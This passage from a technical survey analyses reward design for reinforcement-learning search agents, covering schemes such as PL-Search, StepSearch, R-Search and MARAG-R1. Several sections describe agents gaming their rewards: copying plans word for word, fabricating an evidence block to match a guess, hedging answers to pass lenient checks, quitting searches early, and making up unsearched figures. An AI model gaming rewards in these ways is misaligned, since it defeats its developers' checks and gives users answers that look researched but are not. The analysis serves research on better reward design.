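| Plain sum, a + wb | Trains on *b* alone, at full strength for any *w* | Apply | Yes, if *w* times the difference in *b* exceeds the difference in *a* |
| Multiplied, a(1 + wb) | No update from the reward | Do not apply | A wrong answer cannot outrank a right one, but a partly right answer can |
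| Auxiliary term only at zero | Trains on *b* alone, at full strength for any *w* | Apply only to wrong answers | Yes, if *wb* for a wrong answer exceeds *a* for a partly right one |
| SAW | Trains on *b* alone, at full strength | Apply | Yes, and the threshold moves during training |

When every answer is wrong, training on *b* alone is attractive if *b* measures good searching. It is a bad idea if *b* is a penalty per search, because the agent then scores best by giving up immediately. Adding the auxiliary term only when the correctness reward is zero makes this problem worse, since it would penalize searches on failed questions but not on successful ones. *The Filter Metric is Safety-Critical* cites earlier work in which penalizing the length of wrong answers could make GRPO collapse, and the remedy was to apply the length penalty only to correct answers. Multiplying the terms has the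 opposite drawback, because an agent can make any number of pointless searches on its way to a wrong answer without being penalized.

*Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs* (2026) makes a similar case for multiplying reward terms to control response length. An added length term enters the advantage with a fixed weight even when the answer scores in a group hardly differ. A multiplied term has little effect while answers are poor and gets stronger as they improve. It can still dominate when every answer in a group is right, because the weight cancels there too. This is less worrying because, if the agent cuts its searches too far, some answers become wrong and the answer term separates the rollouts again.

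The last column of the table depends heavily on partial credit. With exact match and a weight below 1, none of the three fixed rules lets a wrong answer outrank a right one. With F1, a wrong answer can outrank a right one. For example, under the rule that adds the auxiliary term only when F1 is zero, a ten-word sentence containing "Pagan dynasty" gets 0.33, while the Pateikkaya rollout gets 0.40.

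Protecting the order within a group does not remove the trade-off between policies, either. The agent in the earlier example could raise its behaviour score from 0.5 to 0.9 by dropping from 40% to 37% accuracy. If it behaves equally well on the questions it gets right and wrong, then with exact match the less accurate policy earns more reward at any weight above 0.075 under the plain sum, above 0.11 if the auxiliary term counts only when the exact-match reward is zero, and above 0.23 under multiplication. Multiplication therefore roughly triples the weight needed to favour the less accurate policy, but an agent can still gain reward by failing a few more questions and behaving better on the rest.

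Gating has some experimental support. Liu, Dong and colleagues repeated their mathematics experiment with the 7-billion-parameter model, giving the length reward only for correct answers. Under GDPO, accuracy on AIME rose from 53.1% to 57.7%, and the share of overlong responses rose from 0.2% to 12.3%. Under GRPO, AIME accuracy rose from 50.2% to 53.3%, but the share of overlong responses rose from 2.1% to 29.2%, and accuracy fell slightly on three of the other four benchmarks. Lowering the length reward's weight also had a steadier effect with gating.

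SAW follows a different idea, that the weights should depend on what the agent has yet to learn. For a term that scores 0 or 1 and succeeds with probability *p*, the coefficient of variation is

$$\sqrt{\frac{1-p}{p}}$$

If an agent gets the format right 95% of the time and the answer right 5% of the time, SAW puts about 95% of the weight on answers, which seems sensible. But SAW gives more weight to any term that is hard to earn. If the agent answers 60% of questions correctly and earns an evidence bonus only 10% of the time, SAW puts nearly four times as much weight on the bonus as on the answer. Developers can counter this by multiplying the weights by fixed priorities, but then they are choosing weights again. Terms that can be negative, such as a penalty for each search, also need to be shifted before the formula makes sense, and the size of the shift affects the weights.

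He and colleagues tested SAW on the same tool-calling task, using the fourth version of the leaderboard. In their runs, the agent learned to call the right tools within about 30 steps and mastered the format later, so the format term is not always the easier one to learn.

| Training | 1.5B, overall accuracy | 3B, overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 31.25% | 34.57% |
| GRPO | 32.55% | 36.27% |
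| GRPO with SAW | 33.53% | 36.35% |
| GDPO | 33.82% | 35.58% |
| GDPO with SAW | 34.02% | 36.62% |

SAW helped in every pairing, but only by 0.1 to 1.0 points, and GDPO on its own did worse than GRPO with the larger model, unlike in the earlier experiment. The figures average four evaluations of each trained model, so they don't measure how much results would vary between training runs. SAW added under 3% to the time per training step, whereas a rival method that compares the gradients of the reward terms more than doubled it. On a second task, summarising Reddit posts, SAW raised GRPO's score from 18.20 to 18.80 out of 20 and GDPO's from 18.80 to 19.07, but the same language model judged the summaries in both training and testing. All of these experiments used two reward terms, and He and colleagues leave three or more to future work. On the multi-turn tool tasks, which are the closest to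 what a search agent does, there was again almost no difference. Adding SAW to GRPO raised the 1.5-billion-parameter model's score from 2.25% to 2.63%, or about three more tasks out of 800.

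## Experiments on rewards for planning

Most multi-hop questions allow several good plans, and a good plan can still end in a wrong answer, so plans are harder to grade than answers. Developers therefore score plans indirectly, for example by checking whether the agent follows the plan, whether the plan resembles one that worked before, or whether it leads to useful searches. In most experiments so far, removing such a score lowers accuracy by a few points. Supervised warm-up and splitting the agent into several models, which often accompany the score, seem to matter at least as much.

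### Scoring whether an agent follows its plan

Qian and colleagues introduced the search agent PL-Search in May 2026. It first lists its sub-questions, then reasons, searches and summarises for each one in turn. Its reward is the F1 score of its answer. If that score is zero, the agent can instead earn up to 0.1 for correct format and up to 0.1 for following its plan.

The plan score compares each sub-question *p* with the reasoning *t* that the agent writes at the same step, and averages the word overlap over the *K* steps:

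$$S = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} \text{F1}(p_k, t_k), \qquad R_{\text{plan}} = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } S > 0.25 \\ S & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Suppose the Burma agent planned to "identify that monarch's father" and later reasons, "Naratheinkha was king, so next I must identify Naratheinkha's father". The two texts have four and ten words and share two, so the overlap is (2 × 2) / (4 + 10), or 0.29. If the other steps score about the same, the agent gets full credit.

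The score depends heavily on length. Even reasoning that contains every word of the sub-question scores above 0.25 only if it is less than seven times as long as the sub-question, so a careful paragraph about which of two kings reigned in 1171 would probably fail.

Xia, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Search-P1*, used a language model as the judge instead. It rates the plan from 0.2 to 1.2 and counts how many planned steps the agent carried out:

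$$S_{\text{self}} = \text{plan rating} \times \frac{\text{steps carried out}}{\text{steps planned}} \times \frac{\text{steps carried out}}{\text{actions taken}}$$

Suppose an agent researching Burma has a plan rated 1, completes two of its three steps, and wastes one of its three searches on Pateikkaya. Its reward is 1 × 2/3 × 2/3, or about 0.44. The last factor, the fraction of searches that were useful, penalises padding, although the pseudocode in the paper's appendix omits it. A one-step plan carried out with one search scores 1 on both fractions, so only the plan rating discourages trivial plans.

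The judge also computes a second score against a reference plan, which a stronger model wrote in advance after being given the correct answer. This score counts the reference steps that the agent covered, in any order, and again divides by the number of actions. The path reward is the higher of the two scores, so an agent that finds a better route than the reference doesn't lose reward. The path counts for 0.3 of the total reward, the answer for 0.6 and the format for 0.1.

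### What the plan reward adds

When Qian and colleagues removed the plan reward, average EM on the four multi-hop benchmarks fell by 0.017 for the base version of Qwen2.5-3B and by 0.025 for the instruction-tuned version. Both versions scored lower on every benchmark. The largest drops were on Bamboogle, which is small and noisy, and without it the average drops are about 0.014 and 0.019. The paper does not report how much results vary between repeated training runs, so the consistency across benchmarks is the best evidence that the effect is real.

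The agent still writes a plan in this ablation, so it measures the value of rewarding the agent for following its plan. It doesn't measure the value of planning. The comparison with AutoRefine, which searches and condenses evidence but writes no plan, covers more:

| Agent, 3 billion parameters | Multi-hop EM, base | Multi-hop EM, instruction-tuned |
|---|---|---|
| AutoRefine | 0.325 | 0.322 |
| PL-Search, supervised warm-up only | 0.326 | – |
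| PL-Search without the plan reward | 0.353 | 0.344 |
| PL-Search | 0.370 | 0.369 |

Without the plan reward, the base model keeps well over half of its gain over AutoRefine, and the instruction-tuned model keeps nearly half. These retained gains come from some mixture of the plan format, the warm-up on example trajectories and the extra training. The split is uncertain because the warm-up examples came from a model trained on the plan reward, so the reward may still have influenced the agents trained without it.

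The paper's main result also doesn't isolate the effect of the plan reward. Across twelve models with 3 to 14 billion parameters, PL-Search beat AutoRefine on multi-hop questions by an average of 0.053, but only the PL-Search agents had the supervised warm-up. Llama3.2-3B-Base also inflates the average. It could not follow AutoRefine's format and scored only 0.151 with AutoRefine, against 0.337 with PL-Search, and the paper warns against reading much into that gap. Without this model, the average gain is 0.041.

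The ablations in *Search-P1* are larger. With a 7-billion-parameter model, average accuracy over seven benchmarks fell from 47.3% to 42.0% without the comparison to a reference plan, and to 44.2% without the check on the agent's own plan. Both scores seem to help. The reference plan helps more, unsurprisingly, since it carries information from a stronger model that had seen the answer. The same judge also awards partial credit for wrong answers, which added another 2.5 points.

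The path reward depends on the quality of its judge. When Xia and colleagues replaced the default judge with the much smaller Qwen3-8B, average accuracy fell from 47.3% to 44.1%. They also report that weighting the path reward too heavily raises the path score but lowers accuracy, although the effect on accuracy was small in the range they tabulate (46.8% at a weight of 0.4).

Their reported gain of 7.7 points over Search-R1 is less convincing than the ablations. They count an answer as correct if the reference appears anywhere in the response, which is more lenient than EM. But on every benchmark, their Search-R1 scores for the 3-billion-parameter model are identical to the EM scores that Qian and colleagues list, so the comparison seems to mix two metrics. This would also explain why, among the public benchmarks, the gains are largest on Natural Questions and TriviaQA, where planning should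 matter least.

A plan reward can also work without a judge or a reference plan. *SubSearch* (Petcu, Kanoulas and de Rijke) lets the agent split a question into up to three sub-queries and scores the split with an embedding model, which turns texts into vectors so that similar meanings lie close together. The score is higher when the sub-queries together stay close to the original question but differ from each other. A second score, answerability, measures how similar each sub-query is to the top three passages it retrieves. Both scores fall to zero when the answer is correct.

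With a 3-billion-parameter base model, these rewards raised average EM over the seven benchmarks to 0.367, compared with 0.322 for an agent that could also split questions but earned its reward from EM. The pattern of gains is odd for a reward meant to improve planning:

| Benchmark | Splitting, EM reward | Splitting, with intermediate rewards |
|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 0.401 | 0.463 |
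| TriviaQA | 0.560 | 0.597 |
| PopQA | 0.404 | 0.435 |
| HotpotQA | 0.302 | 0.362 |
| 2WikiMultihopQA | 0.334 | 0.351 |
| MuSiQue | 0.099 | 0.101 |
| Bamboogle | 0.156 | 0.263 |

The agent improved as much on Natural Questions, where questions usually don't need splitting, as on HotpotQA, and its score on MuSiQue barely changed. Perhaps it mainly learned from the answerability score to word its queries more like encyclopedia text. That would help on any question, but similarity is a weak sign that a passage answers the query. For example, "King of Burma 1171" would return passages very similar to it, including one about the wrong king. The instruction-tuned version collapsed earlier in training than the base version, so Petcu and colleagues trained it for 200 steps instead of 600. It did worse than the base version on every benchmark except MuSiQue.

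### Copying the plan

Qian and colleagues also trained a version of PL-Search without the 0.25 threshold, so the plan reward was just the word overlap. Overlap is highest when the agent repeats the sub-question and writes nothing else, and the agent learned to do this. Around step 90 it was copying its plan word for word into its reasoning, and its average training score fell from 0.6 to 0.1.

This is surprising because copying earned at most 0.1, and only on wrong answers, while a correct answer earned 1. GRPO's normalisation is a likely explanation. When every answer in a group is wrong, the rollout that copies the most gets the highest advantage, however small the weight on the plan. Copying displaces reasoning, so more answers are wrong and such groups become more common. The paper doesn't test this explanation, but the explanation is consistent with the cancellation of weights that Wang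 demonstrated on household tasks.

Copying the plan still earns full credit, but the threshold means it earns no more than ordinary reasoning that shares a few words with the plan. Once every rollout in a group passes 0.25, they all receive the same plan reward and GRPO cancels it. The reward therefore pushes the agent to stay near its plan early in training and has little effect later.

Higher thresholds bring back some of the pressure to copy. At 0.75, reasoning that contains the whole sub-question passes only if it is less than 1.7 times as long as the sub-question. Multi-hop EM was 0.370 with the threshold at 0.25, 0.365 at 0.5 and 0.352 at 0.75. The agent reached 0.353 with no plan reward, so the reward brought no improvement at a threshold of 0.75.

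### The same reward, three failures

The results above come from models that had a supervised warm-up. When Qian and colleagues applied the full reward directly, only one of the models they studied in detail trained stably, and the others failed in different ways. They diagnosed the failures partly from entropy, which measures how evenly a model spreads probability over possible next tokens. A model with low entropy writes nearly the same thing on every attempt.

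The instruction-tuned Qwen2.5-3B started with an entropy near 0.06 and stayed there, which left GRPO with little to compare. The agent learned the outward form of planning without the substance. Asked who sings "All I Can Think About Is Getting You Home", it wrote a plan, skipped its reasoning, sent the same query twice and answered "Guy Sebastian", a name that appeared in none of the retrieved passages. (The singer is Chris Young.)

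Qwen3-4B-Base had the opposite problem. It trained normally for about 50 steps, then its entropy rose sharply above 2.5. Its output format broke down, so it received no reward, and training had no signal to restore the format. In one trace, the search engine returned a passage that listed the correct answer, Anne Meara, among an acting teacher's fellow students. The agent instead chose Dyan Cannon, who only shares the teacher's surname, and then produced strings of disconnected words and symbols.

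The third failure concerned a missing skill, summarising retrieved text. When the base version of Qwen2.5-3B trained on planning first, its entropy fluctuated, and its training score reached 0.55 and then fell to 0.10. In one example, it started with a sensible plan and query but never summarised what it found, and its final answer was "and". The model learned to plan only after 200 steps of training in summarising, and in that order its score rose steadily to 0.69.

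The paper's explanation is that a plan is only useful if the agent can carry a clean result from one step to the next. This is plausible, but the successful agent had also spent 200 more training steps practising searches and text markers before it began training with the plan reward. Giving another agent 200 training steps of search practice without summaries would show whether summarising is the skill that matters.

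Qian and colleagues conclude that the bottleneck is the starting model, not the design of the reward. But their threshold experiment shows that the reward matters too, because the one model that trained successfully also collapsed when they changed a single line of the reward.

To fix this, they used the successful model to generate trajectories and kept 4,500 that had the right structure and a correct answer. Each target model learned to imitate these before its own 200 steps of reinforcement learning, which the models started with entropies between 0.12 and 0.28. Qwen2.5-7B-Base reached an EM of 0.461, whereas when trained directly it had peaked at about 0.405 and then declined.

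Warm-up examples from a stronger teacher, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, gave average EM scores 0.010 to 0.016 lower on three target models than examples from a smaller teacher, and two of those models collapsed in repeated runs. On multi-hop questions alone the difference was under 0.01, so the main benefit of the smaller teacher was stability. The paper's explanation is that the smaller teacher's examples are closer to what the target models can already write.

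Order of learning mattered less in *PilotRL*. Lu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *PilotRL*, trained agents that rewrite their plan after every action, in three stages with different rewards:

1. The agent follows plans from a stronger model, and earns reward for format, for adherence to the plan and for completing the task efficiently.
2. The agent writes its own plans. A rating of each plan for correctness, clarity and standard form replaces the adherence score.
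3. The agent earns reward only for format and efficient completion.

Averaged over three models, the staged agents scored 69.6 on six benchmarks. Using all the rewards at once gave 67.3, and swapping the first two stages gave 68.5. These are relative losses of 3.3% and 1.6%, much smaller than the collapse in PL-Search. Lu and colleagues suggest that the rewards for planning and for following plans conflict when an agent is inexperienced. However, the benchmarks are household tasks, word games and mazes, and one model, DeepSeek-V3, supplied the early plans, simulated the environment and graded the results. An agent could raise its score partly by learning what DeepSeek-V3 tends to grade highly.

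### Training the planner separately

Some developers ease the credit assignment problem by giving planning and answering to different models.

Li, Hu and Wang (2025), in *Encouraging Good Processes Without the Need for Good Answers*, trained a planner without scoring answers. Their method, RLTR, uses a judge model to check whether the planner has made all the tool calls needed to answer the question. The reward is the average of several yes-or-no judgements, minus penalties for repeated and faulty calls. A badly formatted trajectory gets −1. An untrained model then writes the answer from what the planner collected.

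Rewarding a planner for complete tool use suits companies whose users ask questions without reference answers. The training data came from about 4,000 such questions in Chinese, and the planner could search or run code. An agent trained end to end on judgements of its answers had complete tool use on 69.6% of ordinary questions and 44.4% of hard ones. With Qwen3-8B as the planner, these shares were 82.7% and 54.5%. The planner was trained on completeness, so these gains were likely. Accuracy on 855 public questions with known answers is a better test, and it was 51.6%, compared with 45.2% for the end-to-end agent. That agent's reward came from a judge without a reference answer, so the result doesn't show that rewarding completeness would beat rewarding exact match where a reference exists.

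In one example, an agent had to find the temperature difference between Beijing and Shanghai, but it looked up only Beijing and made up the figures for Shanghai. A judge of the final answer accepted the result, but the completeness judge detected the missing search.

The broader check on the judges is less reassuring than it looks. Li and colleagues labelled 925 trajectories by hand as correct or incorrect. The completeness judge agreed with the labels 74.6% of the time, with an F1 of 0.846, and the answer judge 65.3% of the time, with an F1 of 0.762. If this F1 treats "correct" as the positive label, as is usual, one can work out the counts behind these figures:

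| Judge | Correct trajectories approved | Incorrect trajectories rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | about 648 | about 42 |
| Answer | about 513 | about 91 |

The completeness judge agreed more often with people because it approved more of the good trajectories, but it caught fewer than half as many bad ones. At least 70% of the trajectories were good, so a judge that approved everything would have been nearly as accurate. A lenient judge is risky for training because reinforcement learning tends to find whatever the judge wrongly approves.

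Mei, Yang and Chen (2025), in *AI-SearchPlanner*, kept the answer in the reward but not in the trained model. A 7-billion-parameter planner searches and decides when to stop, and a frozen 32-billion-parameter model answers from the collected text. The planner earns

$$R_{\text{outcome}} = \tfrac{1}{2} + \text{correct} - \tfrac{1}{2}\,\text{correct without planning}$$

where both terms are 0 or 1, and the last is 1 if the frozen model gets the question right from memory or after one plain search. Solving a question that simple methods fail on thus earns 1.5, and failing one that they solve earns 0. The frozen model also rates the search process from 0 to 0.5.

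Removing the process rating lowered average accuracy from 0.597 to 0.588. Accuracy fell by about 0.027 on multi-hop benchmarks but rose by about 0.014 on the others. A planner without reinforcement learning scored 0.547.

Removing the subtraction, so that the planner simply earned reward for correct answers, lowered accuracy by 0.09 to 0.506. This is surprising because, for any one question, the subtracted amount doesn't depend on what the planner does, so it can't change which plan is best. On every benchmark, the planner trained without the subtraction scored within 0.007 of one that searches only once per question, which suggests that this run got stuck in single searches. The subtraction may have helped PPO's critic and made training more stable, or the run may have been unlucky. Either way, the drop is poor evidence that rewarding improvement over a baseline teaches better planning.

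Mei and colleagues also added a bonus for unused turns and queries and varied its weight:

| Weight on savings | Search turns per question | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.26 | 0.597 |
| 0.005 | 1.89 | 0.606 |
| 0.05 | 1.76 | 0.599 |
| 0.125 | 1.00 | 0.510 |
| 0.25 | 1.00 | 0.510 |

A small weight cut the number of turns by up to a fifth without reducing accuracy. When the weight was raised from 0.05 to 0.125, the planner stopped doing multi-step search altogether. On the two benchmarks that supplied the training questions, the planner trained at 0.125 used half a turn less than the one trained at 0.05, but its accuracy was about 0.05 lower. If each turn contains one query, using fewer turns added only about 0.02 to the reward, which doesn't make up for the lost accuracy. The planner probably learned to stop after one search before it had learned to use a second one.

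The trained planner also worked with other answering models without retraining. With DeepSeek-R1 it scored 0.648, while DeepSeek-R1 with a single search scored 0.620. The gain of 0.028 was about half of the 0.058 gain with the original 32-billion-parameter model, presumably because DeepSeek-R1 could already answer more of the questions without searching. With Google in place of the Wikipedia copy, the planner raised accuracy on the WebShaper benchmark from 0.204 to 0.366.

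OPERA divides the work further. Liu, Liu and colleagues, in *OPERA*, trained three models one after another, each on the inputs it would receive from the models before it:

| Model | Job | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Planner (7B) | Writes sub-questions with placeholders for earlier results | Sound breakdown, correct placeholders, success of the whole run |
| Answerer (7B) | Decides whether the passages suffice and extracts an answer | Correct decision, EM on the sub-answer, format |
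| Rewriter (3B) | Rewords a query that failed | How high the right documents rank, format |

For the Burma question, the planner's second step might be "find the father of [person from step 1]", and a later stage fills in the name Naratheinkha. Each training group also includes one high-scoring example from DeepSeek-R1, so that fewer groups consist only of failures.

On MuSiQue, the full system reached an EM of 39.7%. The same three models reached 34.8% with ordinary GRPO, 24.3% with supervised training and 21.2% with prompting alone. Removing the planner from the trained system cut EM to 17.1%, and removing the rewriter cut it to 34.5%. Liu, Liu and colleagues conclude that architecture matters more than training, but training added 18.5 points to the prompted system, close to the 22.6 points lost without the planner. Removing the planner is also a harsh test, because the other two models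 had trained on its sub-questions and no longer received them. None of these ablations removes an individual term from the planner's reward. The 4.9-point gain over ordinary GRPO combines the effects of the separate rewards, the training order and the DeepSeek-R1 examples.

OPERA also needs much more supervision than Search-R1, including reference answers for sub-questions and labels for the right documents. It trained on questions from all three of its main benchmarks, so its scores are not comparable with those of PL-Search, which never trained on MuSiQue.

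It is still unclear whether using a separate planner helps in itself. *AI-SearchPlanner* gives some evidence that it does. When a 7-billion-parameter model wrote the answers, the separate planner scored 0.554, against 0.519 for a Search-R1 agent of the same size that both planned and answered. But the two had different rewards, and the planner had trained with a stronger answering model. Lu and colleagues found the opposite on their household tasks and games, where separately trained planners and executors averaged 65.7 and a single model that did both averaged 69.6. However, the separate models did not go through the third stage of training, in which planning and execution adapt to each other. Moonshot AI has since trained its released model Kimi K2.5 with a reward for delegating work.

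### Plans as graphs of queries

The plans described so far are lists, or close to lists. In *Reinforcement Fine-Tuning for Reasoning towards Multi-Step Multi-Source Search*, Shi and Shen (2025) trained a model to write its plan as a graph of queries. Their system, from June 2025, is called Reasoning-Search, or R-Search. A different search agent is also called R-Search.

Each node in the graph is a query with a named source, such as a news search or a search of academic papers, and arrows show which queries depend on which. A program checks that the graph has no loops, works out the order, runs independent queries at the same time and returns all the results together to the model, which then writes its answer. Shi and Shen report that planning once and answering once uses about 70% fewer context tokens and halves the delay compared with earlier systems.

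The reward gives 0.25 for the format, 0.25 for a valid graph and 0.5 for the answer, so a well-formed attempt with a wrong answer gets half the maximum. A valid graph may still be a poor plan, since a single node containing the whole question has no loops. Rewarding structure this way does little harm once every attempt in a group is valid, because the two structural terms then cancel in GRPO and only the answers are compared. Early in training, these terms mostly teach the model to write something that the program can run.

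Writing every query before seeing any results is faster, but it works less well on questions like the Burma one. The model can't put Naratheinkha's name into the second query because it hasn't found the name yet. It could search for "father of the king of Burma from 1171 to 1174", but the search engine might not return the right person. The design is much better suited to comparing two banks' branch networks, because neither query needs the other's result. OPERA's placeholders let a later query use a name found earlier, but each dependent step then has to wait for the one before it.

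## Experiments on rewards for retrieving and using evidence

Multi-hop benchmarks often label the documents that contain the needed facts, so developers can score retrieval more directly than planning. Scoring how the agent uses those documents is harder, because it can find the right page but still answer from memory. In most experiments so far, a reward for finding or using evidence raised scores by one to five points, but in several of them the agent could have earned the same reward without better evidence.

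### Scoring what a search returns

StepSearch, an agent from 2025, receives a reward after every search. Its training data list *n* reference documents for each question. For reference document *i*, let *c* be its highest similarity (a weighted word overlap) to anything the current search returned, and *m* the highest similarity that any earlier search reached. The reward for a search is information gain minus redundancy:

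$$r_{\text{search}} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\max(c_i - m_i,\ 0)\ -\ \frac{\text{passages already seen}}{\text{passages returned}}$$

Suppose the Burma question has two reference documents, the entries on Naratheinkha and Narathu, and each search returns three passages. The first search returns the Naratheinkha entry, with similarities of 0.9 and 0.3 to the two references, so its reward is (0.9 + 0.3) / 2 = 0.6. A later search returns the Narathu entry, which raises the second similarity from 0.3 to 0.9, a gain of 0.6 / 2 = 0.3. But one of its three passages is the Naratheinkha entry again, which adds a penalty of 1/3. The reward for this search is therefore 0.3 − 1/3 ≈ −0.03, even though it found the missing reference document.

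The penalty can easily outweigh the gain. Over a whole trajectory, the gains add up to the final average similarity, which is at most 1 however many searches the agent makes, while the total penalty has no limit. An agent can avoid penalties by wording its queries to retrieve new pages, even irrelevant ones. It can also get some gain from a page that shares many words with a reference but lacks the needed fact.

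StepSearch also earns F1 for its answer and a reward for queries that resemble reference queries, which GPT-4o helped to write. Its developers trained it with PPO and removed the terms in turn. With a 7-billion-parameter base model, average EM on the four multi-hop benchmarks was:

| Reward | Average EM |
|---|---|
| Answer only | 0.322 |
| All terms | 0.362 |
| Without query similarity | 0.357 |
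| Without information gain | 0.340 |
| Without the redundancy penalty | 0.315 |
| Without either per-search term | 0.324 |

Using information gain without the penalty did slightly worse here than using neither term. With the 3-billion-parameter model, however, adding information gain alone to the answer reward raised the average from 0.180 to 0.298, and adding the penalty as well raised it only to 0.300. This small base model hardly learned to chain searches under Search-R1's answer-only reward, so it probably benefited more from a reward for each search. The difference in the penalty's effect may just be variation between training runs.

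StepSearch depends on labelled documents. Zhao, Wang and colleagues avoided that requirement in *R-Search* (2025), which is unrelated to the graph-planning system of the same name. When their agent has finished searching, it copies the relevant passages into an evidence block and then answers. A second, frozen model, Llama-3.2-3B, receives the question and the evidence block and writes its own answer. The reward is

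$$R = \text{F1}(\text{agent's answer}) + \text{F1}(\text{second model's answer}) + \text{format}$$

with up to 0.4 for format. The prompt tells the agent to keep the original wording, but nothing in the reward compares the evidence with the retrieved text. An agent that guesses "Pagan dynasty" after an irrelevant search can write "Narathu belonged to the Pagan dynasty" as its evidence, and the second model will probably give the right answer too. The guess then earns 2.4, as much as a well-researched answer. Looking up each line of evidence in the retrieved text would catch this at almost no cost.

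When Zhao and colleagues removed the evidence block together with its reward, average F1 over seven benchmarks fell from 52.4 to 49.2 with a 3-billion-parameter model and from 58.6 to 57.2 with a 7-billion-parameter one. This ablation can't separate the effect of the reward from the effect of writing the evidence down, which may help on its own. The smaller model's drop may also be partly noise, since a Search-R1 agent that they trained on the same data, also without an evidence block, reached 51.9.

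### Documents and a knowledge graph together

*DynaSearcher* (Hao, Feng and colleagues, 2025) gave an agent a document search and a knowledge graph. Each request contains a query for the document search and the entities and relations to look up in the graph. For the second step of the Burma question, the agent might ask "Who was Naratheinkha's father?" and name the entity "Naratheinkha" and the relation "father". The graph tool searches Wikidata5M, which has over four million entities, and returns facts directly linked to the named entity.

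This changes planning because the agent has to choose an entity and a link to follow before each search. The full Burma question does not fit naturally into one entity and one relation, so the format discourages sending it as a single query. The agent still has to work out the order of the hops, because the tool returns only direct links. It can also fill in the fields without breaking the question into links. In one of the paper's traces, the agent gave the relation as "name of play written in May 2016", which just repeats the query.

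The reward adds document recall (the share of reference documents found) and an adjustment for the number of searches *t* compared with the annotated number of hops *h*:

$$R = R_{\text{answer}} + 0.5\,\big(\text{recall} - \max(-0.2,\ 1 - 0.9^{\,t-h})\big)$$

An agent loses 0.05 for making one search more than the annotated number and gains about 0.06 for making one fewer. The reward for recall normally outweighs this small bonus for stopping early, but not when the searches find nothing. On a three-hop question, an agent that gives up after one useless search earns 0.1 more than one that makes three such searches.

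The answer term also has a loophole, because any answer less than three times as long as the reference gets full marks if it contains the reference anywhere. The five-word answer "Pagan dynasty or Konbaung dynasty" contains the two-word reference, so it counts as correct even though it hedges between two dynasties.

Hao and colleagues added one component at a time to a 7-billion-parameter agent:

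| Training set-up (each row adds to the one above) | F1, familiar benchmarks | EM, familiar benchmarks | F1, new benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Document search, answer and format rewards | 54.2 | 40.9 | 34.4 |
| Prompt that asks for entities and relations | 54.4 | 40.7 | 35.2 |
| Graph tool | 53.9 | 38.0 | 34.3 |
| Recall reward and search adjustment | 58.9 | 46.8 | 38.8 |

The graph tool alone barely changed F1 and lowered EM. Adding the extra reward raised F1 by about five points. The reward might have had the same effect without the graph, but the table has no run that tests this. When Hao and colleagues ran the trained agent without the graph or the filter that removes irrelevant results, F1 on familiar benchmarks fell only to 57.1. Most of the gain therefore doesn't depend on having the graph at test time, although the graph may have helped during training.

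### Four retrieval tools and a limit on calls

Luo, Li and colleagues (2025), in *MARAG-R1*, trained an agent to answer questions about a whole collection of documents, such as how many fit a description. It has a search by meaning, a keyword search, a filter, and an aggregation tool for operations like counting and sorting. The agent first imitates trajectories from GPT-4 and then trains with the reward

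$$R = \text{F1}_{\text{answer}} + \text{F1}_{\text{documents}} + T, \qquad T = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } N \le N^* \\ \max\left(0,\ 1 - \dfrac{N - N^*}{N^*}\right) & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

where *N* is the agent's number of tool calls and *N*\* the number in the expert trajectory. The document score compares the set of retrieved documents with the reference set, so it penalises irrelevant documents as well as missing ones.

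One question in the paper asks for the smallest ID among documents related to an aviation quality inspector, a construction manager who has worked with oil and gas tanks, or collaboration topics. The trained agent proceeded as follows.

1. Search for the inspector: 4 documents.
2. Search for the construction manager: 6 documents.
3. Merge the two lists: 10 documents.
4. Search by keyword for collaboration topics: 34 documents.
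5. Merge again: 44 documents.
6. Take the smallest ID: 21, which is correct.

The paper does not list the reference documents for this question, so suppose there are 40, and that the agent found 8 of them in its first two searches and 28 in the keyword search. The document score is 2 × 36 / (44 + 40), or 0.86. If the expert also made six calls, the total reward is 1 + 0.86 + 1 = 2.86. If the expert needed only four, *T* falls to 0.5 and the total to 2.36.

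Document 21 came from the keyword search, so an agent that ran only this search and took the minimum would also have answered correctly. Its document score would be 2 × 28 / (34 + 40), or 0.76, for a total of 2.76. Ignoring two of the three descriptions in the question would lower its total by only 0.10.

Luo, Li and colleagues call *T* a tool exploration reward, but it gives full credit for any number of calls from zero up to the expert's number, so it can only discourage calls. The average number of calls was 6.27 after imitation and 6.32 after reinforcement learning, so there is little sign of extra exploration.

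| Training, 14-billion-parameter model | Answer F1 | Document F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 28.92 | 39.83 |
| Imitation, then all three terms | 31.22 | 42.11 |
| Without the tool term | 29.45 | 39.54 |
| Without the document term | 28.87 | 39.53 |
| Without the answer term | 13.78 | 24.48 |

Without either auxiliary term, reinforcement learning added almost nothing to imitation. In the last row, with only the document and tool terms, training reduced document F1 by 15 points, even though document F1 made up half of the reward. A trade-off between the two terms is an unlikely cause, because making fewer calls than the expert earns nothing extra. Unstable training seems more plausible. Reinforcement learning also helped smaller models less, raising answer F1 by 1.25 points with 7 billion parameters and by 0.08 with 3 billion.

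### Did the agent need the evidence, and did it use it?

An agent may retrieve every relevant document and still answer from memory. In *Search-G1* (August 2026), Cheng, Ma and colleagues introduced a reward that depends on whether the agent needed to search and whether its answer relied on the results.

Rewarding only searching or only reliance on the results can give an agent credit for unwanted behavior. If it is rewarded just for searching when it doesn't know the answer, it gets credit even when it ignores the results and guesses correctly. Rewarding just reliance gives it credit for looking up things it already knew, as long as it answers from the page.

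Both properties are measurable by experiment. To test necessity, one can ask the model the question without a search tool. To test reliance, one can delete the retrieved text from the transcript just before the answer and see whether the model now answers differently. Doing this for every rollout would be slow, so Cheng and colleagues run the tests on a separate set of questions and train two small classifiers, called readouts, to predict the results from the model's internal activations. Let *b* be the predicted chance that the model can answer without searching, and *d* the predicted chance that deleting the evidence would change the answer. Then

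$$R = \begin{cases} 1 + \lambda\, d\,(1-b) - \eta\,[\text{more than one search}] & \text{correct, with search} \\ 1 + \alpha\, b & \text{correct, without search} \end{cases}$$

The bracket equals 1 if the agent searched more than once and 0 otherwise. Wrong answers receive a fixed lower reward, and badly formatted answers receive an even lower one.

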